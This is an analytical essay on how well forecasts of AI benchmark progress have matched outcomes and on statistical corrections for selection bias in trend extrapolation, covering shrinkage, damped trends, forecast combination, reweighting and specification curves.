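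When cleaning the data for these 120 records, Wagenvoort kept only series that covered a complete S-curve and removed the declining phase at the end of a technology's life, outliers, and series that closely matched others. Requiring a complete curve makes sense for a study of ceilings, since nobody can check an estimated ceiling until the technology reaches its actual one. But it excludes technologies that are still growing, some of which may have unusually high ceilings, and those that collapsed before levelling off. Their absence could bias the forecasts in either direction.

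Leaving out technologies that collapsed matters most for how wide a forecast's range should be. Nuclear power, which failed Farmer and Lafond's test for falling costs, appears in Wagenvoort's thesis as a case of "exogenous disruption", meaning something outside the model interrupted its growth. A forecaster cannot know in advance which technologies will escape such an interruption. If a 90% range is accurate for technologies that complete their curves, but one technology in ten is cut short and ends up below the range, the range will contain the outcome only 81% of the time.

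## How forecasts of AI benchmarks have turned out

If forecasters extend AI trends that were steep by luck, outcomes should on average fall short of their forecasts. Since 2021, several groups have recorded forecasts of AI benchmarks and later scored them against the results.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned one of the first sets of benchmark forecasts in August 2021. Professional forecasters on Hypermind competed for prizes by predicting the best score on four benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt scored the first year's forecasts in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of predicting events). Its review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*,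 covers the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known. For 2025, Epoch AI helped review a survey of 421 people by the website AI Digest, and Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated scores on three of the same benchmarks.

| Forecaster and date | Method | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 | Judgement | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Judgement | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 68% |
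| Hypermind, 2021 | Judgement | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Hypermind, 2021 | Judgement | Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |
| Steinhardt, 2022 | Judgement | MATH, June 2023 | Slightly too high | 69.6% |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Judgement | Four AI results | 24.6% average chance | All four happened |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Judgement | The same four results | 9.7% average chance | All four happened |
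| AI Digest survey | Judgement | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| AI Digest survey | Judgement | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| AI Digest survey | Judgement | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| AI Digest survey | Judgement | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| AI Digest survey | Judgement | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, early 2025 | Extrapolation | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
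| Pimpale and colleagues, early 2025 | Extrapolation | Cybench, January 2026 | 66% | 82% |
| Pimpale and colleagues, early 2025 | Extrapolation | RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 |

Benchmark results exceeded the forecasts more often than they fell short, the opposite of what we would expect if the charge were right. But only the forecasts in the last three rows come from extending a trend with a formula, and several rows cover the same benchmark in the same year.

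### The tournaments of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021, the best system solved 6.9% of MATH. Hypermind forecasters expected that score to rise by about 0.7 in log-odds by the following June. It rose by 2.6, to around 50%, a level they had not expected until 2025. The record result came out on the day the question closed, so a one-day delay would have made their forecast look much better.

Hypermind's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter on some questions, which may explain part of their error. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, for an unrestricted forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

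Progress was slower than expected only on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading changes to a picture.

The forecasts did better in the second year. Steinhardt registered his own in July 2022. He made them partly by listing likely improvements, such as larger models and more training on mathematics, and estimating how much each would add. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecast was good on MATH but far too low on MMLU. Steinhardt cautions that experts who choose to register forecasts may be more accurate than those who don't.

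The institute's 2022 tournament included questions about AI performance on MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts had given it 8.6%.

Across all 38 resolved questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and weapons, individual participants failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, but had no clear advantage over the algorithm. This is good evidence for extrapolation as a default, but weaker evidence about AI in particular, because some of the algorithm's success came from quantities that were changing slowly and continued to do so.

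### Forecasts for 2025

The survey's median forecasts were close to the outcomes on most of the five benchmarks. In log-odds, the outcome was 0.55 below the forecast on SWE-bench Verified, almost equal to it on FrontierMath, 0.57 above it on OSWorld and 1.03 above it on Cybench. OSWorld tests computer use, and Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions.

Some respondents kept their Cybench forecasts low because they expected a selection effect. They thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test, since these might attract scrutiny. Companies were less reluctant to publish them than these respondents expected. Other respondents called the benchmark hard and did not extrapolate its trend.

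Some respondents argued that SWE-bench Verified scores were on the steep part of an S-curve and that companies were training for the test. Epoch AI's reviewer agreed with both points and was puzzled that the score had not come closer to 90%. Epoch AI had found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one of the many models it ran. For a forecast of 88% to come true, a single model would have had to do slightly better than all of those models combined.

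The FrontierMath forecasts come closest to the alleged error. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast made before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual outcome, and the median made afterwards was around 10% above it. The 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, whereas Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%, so respondents who extrapolated from the announcement were relying on a favorable score as well as a sudden jump.

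Respondents could also give 80% intervals. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of the valid intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended share. This is weaker evidence of good calibration than it seems, because the hundreds of intervals covered only five outcomes, and coverage ranged from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified.

Two of the outcomes are uncertain. The RE-Bench result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested some models that might have done better. OSWorld's designers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the test that forecasters had in mind differed somewhat from the one evaluators used.

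Cotra, who came third in the survey, made a different mistake from most respondents. In a January 2026 post on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was too optimistic on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, which she forecast a week before the o3 announcement. Taken alone, her record gives some support to the charge.

### From release date to score in two steps

Pimpale and colleagues provide a purer test of extrapolation because their forecasts came from two fitted curves. The first predicts a general measure of capability from release date, and the second predicts the benchmark score from that measure. Only the first is limited to frontier models, while the second can use every model with a score because weaker models should follow the same relationship.

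They tried two measures of general capability, Chatbot Arena ratings and PC-1 (the first principal component of scores on several benchmarks). They also tried predicting the score directly from the date. They repeated all three approaches with training computation in place of the date, for a total of six methods.

A little algebra shows what the extra step changes. If the rating is R = a·t + b and the log-odds of the score are c·R + d, then:

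log-odds of the score = (c × a)·t + (c × b + d)

The two-step fit still gives a straight line in time, like a direct fit of score against date, but its slope comes from different data. A direct fit takes the slope from a few record-breaking scores on the benchmark. The two-step fit multiplies a, the yearly gain in rating, by c, the gain in log-odds per rating point across all the models, so one lucky record on the benchmark has less influence. The method does not protect against choosing a benchmark that really does improve faster than most, because c will be high for that benchmark.

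The researchers tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks from a public leaderboard. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of roughly equal size. To predict each group after the first, they fitted each method to all the earlier groups.

Predicting PC-1 from date, and then the score from PC-1, had the lowest error on frontier models, at 8.2 percentage points. Using the Arena rating instead of PC-1 gave an error of 9.5 points, and predicting the score directly from date gave 12.5. The researchers chose the Arena version for their forecasts because almost every frontier model has a rating. But when they used training computation instead of date as the input, adding the Arena rating raised the error from 11.9 points to 19.7. The backtest contained few frontier models, so a difference of three points is weak evidence for one method over another.

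They made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, one assuming low elicitation (the effort put into getting the best performance from a model) and one assuming high. With low elicitation, meaning their own plain scaffold, they expected 54% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% on Cybench by January 2026. The published records can't be used to check these forecasts, because the best entries usually rely on much more elaborate scaffolds. The fair comparison is with the high-elicitation forecasts in the table, which were about 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench.

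The forecast for RE-Bench was further off. The researchers expected models to match the human experts' score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that score about a year before the central date. Some of the gap comes from elicitation, since the forecast used scores for eight models that METR had tested with little effort to improve their performance. The researchers had also warned that their method might be too conservative because it ignored the new reasoning models.

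The formula and the survey's median gave almost the same forecast on SWE-bench Verified and similar forecasts on Cybench, and missed in the same direction both times. These shared errors suggest that something about the benchmarks or the year was hard to foresee, whichever method people used.

### Testing whether progress sped up

Forecasts made before a real acceleration will be too low even if the forecaster chose a fair trend. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for an acceleration by comparing how well different curves predicted held-out data.

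The four metrics were the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model writes machine-learning code and has five attempts to submit a working program without outside tools.

For each metric, the researchers tried eight curves. The simplest was a straight line. Others bent upwards at different rates, up to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. Another was a pair of separate lines, one for models with reasoning and one for models without. The researchers fitted each curve to the earliest data, predicted the later data, then added one more observation and repeated this. Their main measure, chosen in advance, was the average error over the following six months.

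The two separate lines predicted best on the first three metrics, and they showed the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several of the curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so the test is good evidence that progress on these metrics sped up, but it can't establish the shape of the speed-up. A single straight line predicted WeirdML V2 best. Besides the short earlier record, Epoch AI's explanation is that companies have not focused their recent training on work under such tight limits.

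The researchers could use only benchmarks that had scores for models released over a long period. This requirement excluded benchmarks that saturated quickly or that people stopped running, which helps explain why the metrics lean towards mathematics and programming. The capabilities index also includes some of the same problems as the mathematics index, so the three accelerating metrics are weaker evidence of acceleration than three independent metrics would be.

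Holding back data also doesn't remove every advantage of hindsight. The first training period for the capabilities index ended in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so nobody would have proposed a separate trend line for them at the time.

Results since then mostly support the faster trend. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the index was growing by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. Epoch AI's earlier *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* also found faster growth, from about 8 to 15 points a year, but dated the change to April 2024. The choice of method therefore affects the estimated start of the acceleration more than its estimated size.

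In the September data, a straight line through the nine record-setting reasoning models released by the end of 2025 rises by about 13 points a year. It predicts 160.7 for 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5. It predicts 163.7 for 1 September, but no model had beaten 162.5 by then. The line is therefore too low in June and too high in September, each time by less than two months of progress. Extending the line for non-reasoning models to June gives only about 144. Epoch AI has re-estimated the scores since 2025, so this hindcast is slightly easier than a real forecast would have been.

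The record will have to rise faster than usual for the longer forecasts to come true. In January, Cotra predicted that the index would reach 169 by the end of 2026, and Epoch AI's line gives 169.9. Reaching Cotra's figure from the September level would require a gain of 6.5 points in four months. The trend's usual pace would add fewer than five, though one strong release could make up the difference.

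### Why so many forecasts were too low

Acceleration explains some of the errors well. People who made forecasts in 2022 could not have extrapolated the effect of reasoning models, and Pimpale and colleagues fitted their curves almost entirely to older models. But acceleration can't explain the forecasting error on MATH in 2022, two years before reasoning models existed. The jump in MATH scores that year came from Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text.

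The speed-up may continue. According to a summary on the website Globaia, METR found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the following 12 months in its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR also said its view of those bottlenecks had changed several times.

Caution is another possible explanation, particularly for superforecasters, who gave lower odds than the experts to all four AI results. Expecting little change is usually sensible. On the tournament's full set of questions, individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that predicted no change.

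However, the same people were much too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. General caution would have made these forecasts too low as well, so the low AI forecasts must have a more specific cause. Some superforecasters were probably missing information. Their first forecasts for MATH in 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55% because they had not taken Minerva's score of 50.3% into account.

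It is hard to test whether selection inflates trends using short-range forecasts. In the earlier example of 20 metrics, luck inflated the steepest slope by 0.33 doublings a year. A one-year forecast would therefore overshoot by 0.33 doublings on average, with a standard error of about 0.63 from ordinary variation. Detecting the overshoot at two standard errors would take about 15 independent forecasts. At five years, the overshoot and the standard error are both about 1.7 doublings, so four forecasts would be enough.

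The 2025 survey covered five benchmarks in a single year, and one strong model could raise the scores on all of them. Its results are evidence against a large overshoot but are compatible with one the size of the example's. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends more tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. These would help identify good forecasters quickly but would provide little evidence about whether a slope lasts for five years.

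### Which benchmarks get a forecasting question

The forecasting record has its own selection effects, starting with the choice of questions. Steinhardt's original four benchmarks were not simply those on which progress was fast. They included a robustness test on which progress turned out to be slow. They also included MATH, which his group had created and which at least one person had told them was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

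His second review covered only MATH and MMLU, which he called the two most notable benchmarks, and the institute's tournament covered the same two. Neither included the benchmark on which forecasters had been too optimistic. A reader who started with these later results would therefore see more consistent evidence of underestimated progress than the original tournament provided.

The 2025 survey used benchmarks related to AI research and development because its designers were interested in scenarios where AI automates that work. Scores on some were already rising, but the survey also included FrontierMath, which stood at 2% when the survey opened. But all five benchmarks had plenty of room for improvement and enough attention that companies or evaluators were likely to publish new scores. A question about an obscure benchmark may never be resolved if nobody tests the latest models on it.

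This filter could produce forecasts that are too low even if progress did not accelerate. A forecaster who sees scores that are low and have not risen may predict slow progress, although designers often choose tasks that are only just out of reach. Testing this explanation would require asking forecasters about a random sample of new benchmarks, including those that later attracted no interest.

A measure can also be dropped after people have forecast it. The survey's median respondent gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the forecast could not be scored.

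Cotra tried to move beyond benchmarks by forecasting whether AI could do ten practical tasks by the end of 2026. She gave five easier ones an 80% chance each and five harder ones 20%, so she expected about five successes. When she scored them in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI systems had clearly managed two, playing Pokémon and solving the hardest problem in that year's mathematics olympiad. She thought they had probably managed a simple video game too, and had met the spirit of the task of producing publishable mathematics. Planning a wedding was still far off. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. She also noted that she picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

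### Forecasts about the wider world

Forecasts of revenue, risk and public opinion have missed in both directions. The median respondent to the 2025 survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a starting point of $4.7 billion, which was several months out of date. Many respondents seemed to expect revenue to double or triple. They had chosen to extend a steep trend, but growth accelerated, and revenue rose almost fivefold from the better starting figure of $6.4 billion. Tripling that figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

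Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI's risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise to "high", and it did. In a separate study of AI and epidemics, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) found that in early 2025 AI had crossed one critical threshold that most experts had not expected it to reach until 2030.

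The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that both groups expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had expected nine months earlier. Within weeks, METR's time horizon had nearly reached the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026.

The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. The report chooses which predictions to make and may prefer bold ones, so its hit rate reflects its willingness to take risks more than any general forecasting bias.

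Employment is the clearest case of a forecast that overestimated change. In last year's McKinsey survey of companies, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) found that only about half that share now report a decline. Even so, the share expecting a decline in the coming year has risen to 39%.

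## Correcting a forecast for selection

Forecasts of AI benchmarks have more often been too low than too high, so automatically discounting every steep trend would have made many of them worse. The size of a correction should depend on how the trend was chosen and how noisy its record is. Forecasters should choose the metrics and the starting date before they see the slopes, because otherwise they can adjust these choices until the answer looks right.

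1. Name the target capability and the result that would count as reaching it.
2. List every metric that could stand in for it, including stalled and retired ones, before looking at any slopes.
3. Fix the fitting rule, including the starting date, the scale and which models count.
4. Hindcast the rule, choosing the metrics afresh at each past date.
5. Shrink the slopes towards a suitable average.
6. Widen the interval.
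7. Report the forecast under every reasonable combination of choices.

### Before looking at the slopes

Naming the target before choosing a metric keeps a forecaster from settling for whatever the fastest-rising metric measures. "AI will automate software engineering" is too vague to test. A testable version is "An AI agent completes 80% of month-long software projects to the client's satisfaction", which makes it clear that a 50% time horizon measures something easier.

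The list of metrics protects against survivorship bias. For each metric, the forecaster should record the first and last scores and why people stopped running it. A benchmark with a single score has no slope, but it belongs on the list because it shows how much of the record is missing. The list can't include abilities that nobody has tried to measure.

Evidence from other fields suggests that the missing cases have a moderate effect, about one percentage point a year for both Farmer and Lafond's technologies and investment funds in long samples. For AI, the closest thing to a full list of cases is the 190 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues found in developers' reports, but they did not estimate slopes.

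### Registering the rule and testing it

Preregistration means publishing the metric, the fitting rule and the forecast before the outcome is known. It prevents forecasters from picking a flattering window afterwards. A window fixed in advance would have avoided the five-year overshoot of 0.7 doublings in the earlier example of a metric with constant drift. Preregistration can't undo a choice the forecaster made because the past curve was already steep.

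Forecasting tournaments routinely register forecasts, and some individual forecasters do too. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos on 7 April, before METR had tested the model. It fitted a line relating models' general capability scores to their time horizons. The line explained 97.7% of the variation among 14 reasoning models and implied a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos. That was also the longest horizon METR's suite could reliably measure, so a higher result would have been hard to interpret. A registered forecast needs a metric that can reliably measure results both above and below the predicted value.

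Publicly registering a forecast mainly prevents its author from quietly dropping it after a miss. It is unclear whether registration also makes forecasts more accurate, because the AI record contains no direct comparison of registered and unregistered forecasts.

The hindcast comes next because it shows how large the later corrections should be. A forecaster can check, for example, whether extending past trends at half their slope would have been more accurate than extending them at full slope. Pimpale and colleagues used hindcasts to choose their method.

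Testing whether a trend will continue requires holding back later models. Nguyen and Fithian held back tasks instead. They divided METR's 79 task families into five groups, fitted success curves to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. The flexible curves beat the simpler baseline on all 12 measures of accuracy. This is good evidence that flexible curves estimate each model's horizon better, but weak evidence about whether the trend will continue, because the fits didn't use release dates.

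### Shrinking the slopes in six domains

As an invented example, suppose we estimate that AI is improving in six domains at 3.0, 2.2, 1.7, 1.4, 0.8 and 0.5 doublings a year, each with a standard error of 0.5. The mean is 1.6 and the variance of the estimates is 0.84. Subtracting the error variance of 0.25 gives an estimated true variance of 0.59. The shrinkage factor is therefore 0.59/0.84, or 0.70, and the corrected estimate for the fastest domain is 1.6 + 0.70 × 1.4, or about 2.6 doublings a year.

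If the target needs eight doublings, the forecast depends on which domain the target resembles:

| Assumption about the target | Doublings a year | Years to eight doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Improves like the fastest domain, raw slope | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Improves like the fastest domain, shrunk slope | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| True slope correlates at 0.5 with the fastest domain's | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Improves like the average domain | 1.6 | 5.0 |
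| Improves like the slowest domain, shrunk slope | 0.8 | 9.7 |

Correcting for noise delays the forecast date by about five months. Switching from the fastest domain to the average one delays it by almost two more years, so the choice of domain matters more than the noise.

Missing domains affect the forecast for an average domain much more than the forecast for the fastest one. Suppose the forecaster had overlooked two stalled domains with measured slopes of zero. Adding them lowers the mean slope to 1.2 and lengthens the forecast for an average domain from 5.0 years to 6.7. The fastest domain's shrunk slope stays at about 2.6, because the extra spread raises the shrinkage factor and offsets the lower mean. A full list of domains therefore matters most when the target has no metric of its own.

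Shrinkage has a good record in other fields. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) applied it to baseball averages, toxoplasmosis infection rates and a simulated statistical problem. In each case the mean squared error was less than half that of the unadjusted averages. The gain would be smaller in the six-domain example, where the standard error of each slope would fall from 0.50 to about 0.42.

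Six domains are also too few to estimate the shrinkage factor well. If the true slopes follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the factor runs from about 0.24 to 0.95, which puts the fastest domain's date between 2.7 and 4.1 years away. Many shrinkage methods assume that errors are independent and can perform very poorly when they aren't. Errors in AI domains are unlikely to be independent because the domains share models.

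METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares trends for several kinds of work, so it is a natural place to try shrinkage on AI. Published AI forecasts rarely, if ever, shrink slopes this way, so the benefit for AI metrics is untested.

### Widening the interval

Shrinkage gives a better central estimate but leaves a lot of uncertainty. For the fastest domain in the example, a 95% interval for the slope runs from about 1.8 to 3.4 doublings a year, which puts the forecast date 2.3 to 4.5 years away. For an unmeasured domain drawn from the same group, even an 80% interval runs from 3 to 16 years, and there is about a 3% chance that the domain isn't improving at all.

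These ranges cover only uncertainty about the slope. Farmer and Lafond's formula adds the effect of future shocks, and the evidence for using it comes from thousands of forecasts of technology costs. In AI, Saks's adjustment for repeated attempts widened one published range by about 29%. Widening a range makes overconfidence less likely but can't correct a forecast centred on the wrong domain.

### Damping the trend

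Shrinkage lowers a slope once, whereas damping makes it flatter with every step into the future. Everette Gardner and Ed McKenzie developed the standard method in the 1980s. Its forecast for m periods ahead is:

forecast = current level + (φ + φ² + … + φᵐ) × current trend

With φ = 1, the trend continues in a straight line. With φ below 1, each period adds less than the one before, and total future growth can't exceed φ/(1 − φ) times the current growth per period. That limit is nine periods of growth at the current rate when φ = 0.9, and one period when φ = 0.5.

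Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, tested damped trends on 1,001 business, economic and demographic series. The average error was 16.2% with damping and 18.1% with a straight line. The gap widened at longer horizons, from 8.3% versus 8.7% one step ahead to 21.7% versus 24.8% at 18 steps. Median errors differed less, at 8.4% and 8.8%, so much of the benefit came from avoiding very large misses.

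The evidence is weaker for yearly data, which are closer to most long-range AI forecasts. In a smaller sample, the fitting procedure damped only about 20% of the yearly series and was about as accurate as a straight line. A rival system that damped every series tracked well below the data when the trend was strong. Gardner and McKenzie called that approach overly conservative.

Later results from the M3 forecasting competition, which used 3,003 series, give more support to damping. In *Why the damped trend works*, Gardner and McKenzie (2009) found that the best-fitting version damped the trend in 71% of annual series with one method of setting the starting values and in 57% with another. With the second method, the most common choice for annual series was a random walk with undamped drift, the model that Farmer and Lafond used.

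Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, says only one method has beaten the damped trend in an empirical study. That method, which did better in the M3 forecasting competition, was also conservative, since it is equivalent to simple smoothing plus half the slope of a fitted straight line. But Gardner warns that damping can make forecasts too low for strongly trending series, and many AI metrics trend strongly.

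In the six-domain example, the damping parameter affects the forecast far more than the correction for noise. With the shrunk slope of 2.6 doublings a year and no damping, eight doublings take 3.1 years. With φ = 0.9 a year they take 4.0 years, with 0.8 they take 6.7, and with 0.75 the metric never reaches eight doublings. Three yearly changes in a benchmark are too few to distinguish between these values of φ.

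In the closest attempt to apply this idea to an AI metric, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models and found that growth had passed its inflection point in June 2025. The curve's typical error on those models was about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the fitted ceiling can't have been much above five hours. Within weeks of the paper's publication, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours.

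Ge and colleagues correctly showed that the existing data could support more than one future. They were not trying to make a rigorous forecast, but their result also shows the risk of choosing a damped curve because it fits the past more closely.

### Combining forecasts

Averaging several methods protects against picking the wrong one. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 50 years of research and concludes that simple averages are hard to beat. In the M4 competition, an equally weighted average came third on yearly series. *The M4 Competition* reports in its abstract that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations.

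In theory, a forecaster can do better than equal weights by giving more weight to methods with smaller and less correlated errors. But with five methods, this requires estimating five variances and ten covariances, which equal weights don't need, and there are only a few independent hindcasts for AI metrics.

Combining forecasts helps most when their errors fall on opposite sides of the truth. Wang and colleagues note that this is rare, because forecasters usually rely on overlapping information and similar methods. Averaging three equally accurate forecasts reduces the typical error by 42% if their errors are independent, but by only 7% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

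Averaging forecasts can't correct an error that every method shares. For example, averaging Cotra's forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2026 with an extrapolation of the long-run trend would have given about 22 hours, but METR reported roughly 40 in November. Lifland and colleagues have used several methods side by side to forecast AI timelines, but the record is still too short to show whether combining them improves accuracy.

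### Reweighting metrics to match the work

Reweighting replaces the mix of tasks that benchmark designers chose with the mix in the target capability. The estimated slope is the average of the domains' shrunk slopes, weighted by each domain's share of the target's work. Suppose the two slowest of the six domains make up 60% of a job and the other four make up 10% each. The weighted slope is 1.33 doublings a year, which moves the forecast date from 5.0 years away to 6.0.

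This calculation assumes that faster progress in one domain can make up for slower progress in another. If the job requires every part to work, the date depends on the slowest domain, and the answer is closer to ten years. Uneven weights also make the estimate noisier, since these six domains provide about as much information as 4.5 equally weighted ones.

Reweighting can't correct for work that no metric covers. METR says its tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and no set of weights on those tasks would represent nursing or sales. A sampling frame at least shows how much of the target the metrics leave out.

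Researchers have reweighted AI tasks only in a limited way. Nguyen and Fithian compared three weighting schemes for METR's suite. A family of 16 similar tasks counts 16 times as much as a single unrelated task if every task gets equal weight, four times as much under METR's intermediate scheme, and the same if every family gets equal weight. Nguyen and Fithian's curves beat the baseline under all three schemes, which is reassuring. But none of the schemes weights tasks to match the work people do in the economy, and no published time-horizon trend seems to do so either.

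### Reporting every reasonable choice

A specification curve shows the result of every reasonable combination of analysis choices, ordered from lowest to highest. Three starting dates, two scales, two rules for which models count and two comparison groups would give 24 forecasts. Readers can see whether the headline forecast is typical or extreme.

ErnestScribbler has already tested many of the choices for METR's time horizon, and varying them changed the doubling time far less than the horizons themselves. The range should therefore describe the quantity being forecast.

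*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate matches that of METR's human testers, which produces the absurd figure in the title for Claude Opus 4.5. If well-motivated people could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the figure falls to 35.9 minutes, but the estimated date for reaching human level moves only from early to late 2026. The forecast would therefore have looked worthless if reported as a range of horizons and fairly robust if reported as a range of dates, though neither range would show whether the underlying method is sound.

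The share of specifications that give a particular answer is not a probability, because they all use the same data and an analyst can change the share by adding near-copies of one specification. Specifications for different targets should also stay separate. In the six-domain example, 3.1 years and 5.0 years are answers to different questions, so their average would be hard to interpret.

### When correcting makes a forecast worse

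Damping makes a forecast less accurate when progress speeds up. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Extending the seven-month doubling time for a year and a half gives about five hours, and damping with φ = 0.9 a year lowers that to four. METR's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had announced by September 2026, was about 40 hours. METR's suite changed in the meantime, but far too little to explain a tenfold difference. Damping would have added about an hour to the error, most of which came from missing the acceleration.

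This objection is strongest when the faster slope has a known cause that is still operating, such as the training of reasoning models, and has already predicted later results well. It is weak when the only evidence is a recent period of steep growth. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers what would happen if time horizons doubled every month after Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon it estimated was probably more than 40 hours. Seven months at that pace would multiply the horizon by 128. The post called this scenario unlikely, and METR's November estimate for GPT-6 Astra was still only about a working week.

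The group average can also be the wrong comparison. *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* discusses which other cases should influence an estimate, a problem it calls "relevance". Suppose a computer can grade the work in the three fastest of the six domains but not in the three slowest. Shrinking each slope towards the average of the three domains in its own group gives the fastest domain 2.5 doublings a year instead of 2.6, so its forecast hardly changes. But the forecast for an unmeasured domain changes from 5.0 years to 3.5 if a computer can grade the work and 8.9 if it can't.

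The objection holds when the forecaster chose the dividing feature before seeing the slopes and the feature also predicts slopes in other data. A forecaster who sorts the domains by slope and then finds a reason for the split reintroduces the selection effect.

Finally, people may track a metric because it matters. Software engineering is an obvious skill to track when forecasting automated AI research, and companies have good reasons to keep investing in it. Adjusting its trend towards that of household robotics would make little sense. The forecaster should still correct for noise, but doesn't need to lower the forecast just because AI is improving at software engineering unusually fast.

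That argument is much weaker for forecasts of other work. It also weakens if companies train for the metric itself, since the score can then rise faster than the skill it stands for. Forecasters can check for this directly by testing models on new tasks of the same kind that developers have not seen. If models do about as well on these as on the original tasks, the forecaster has a good reason to keep the steep slope.
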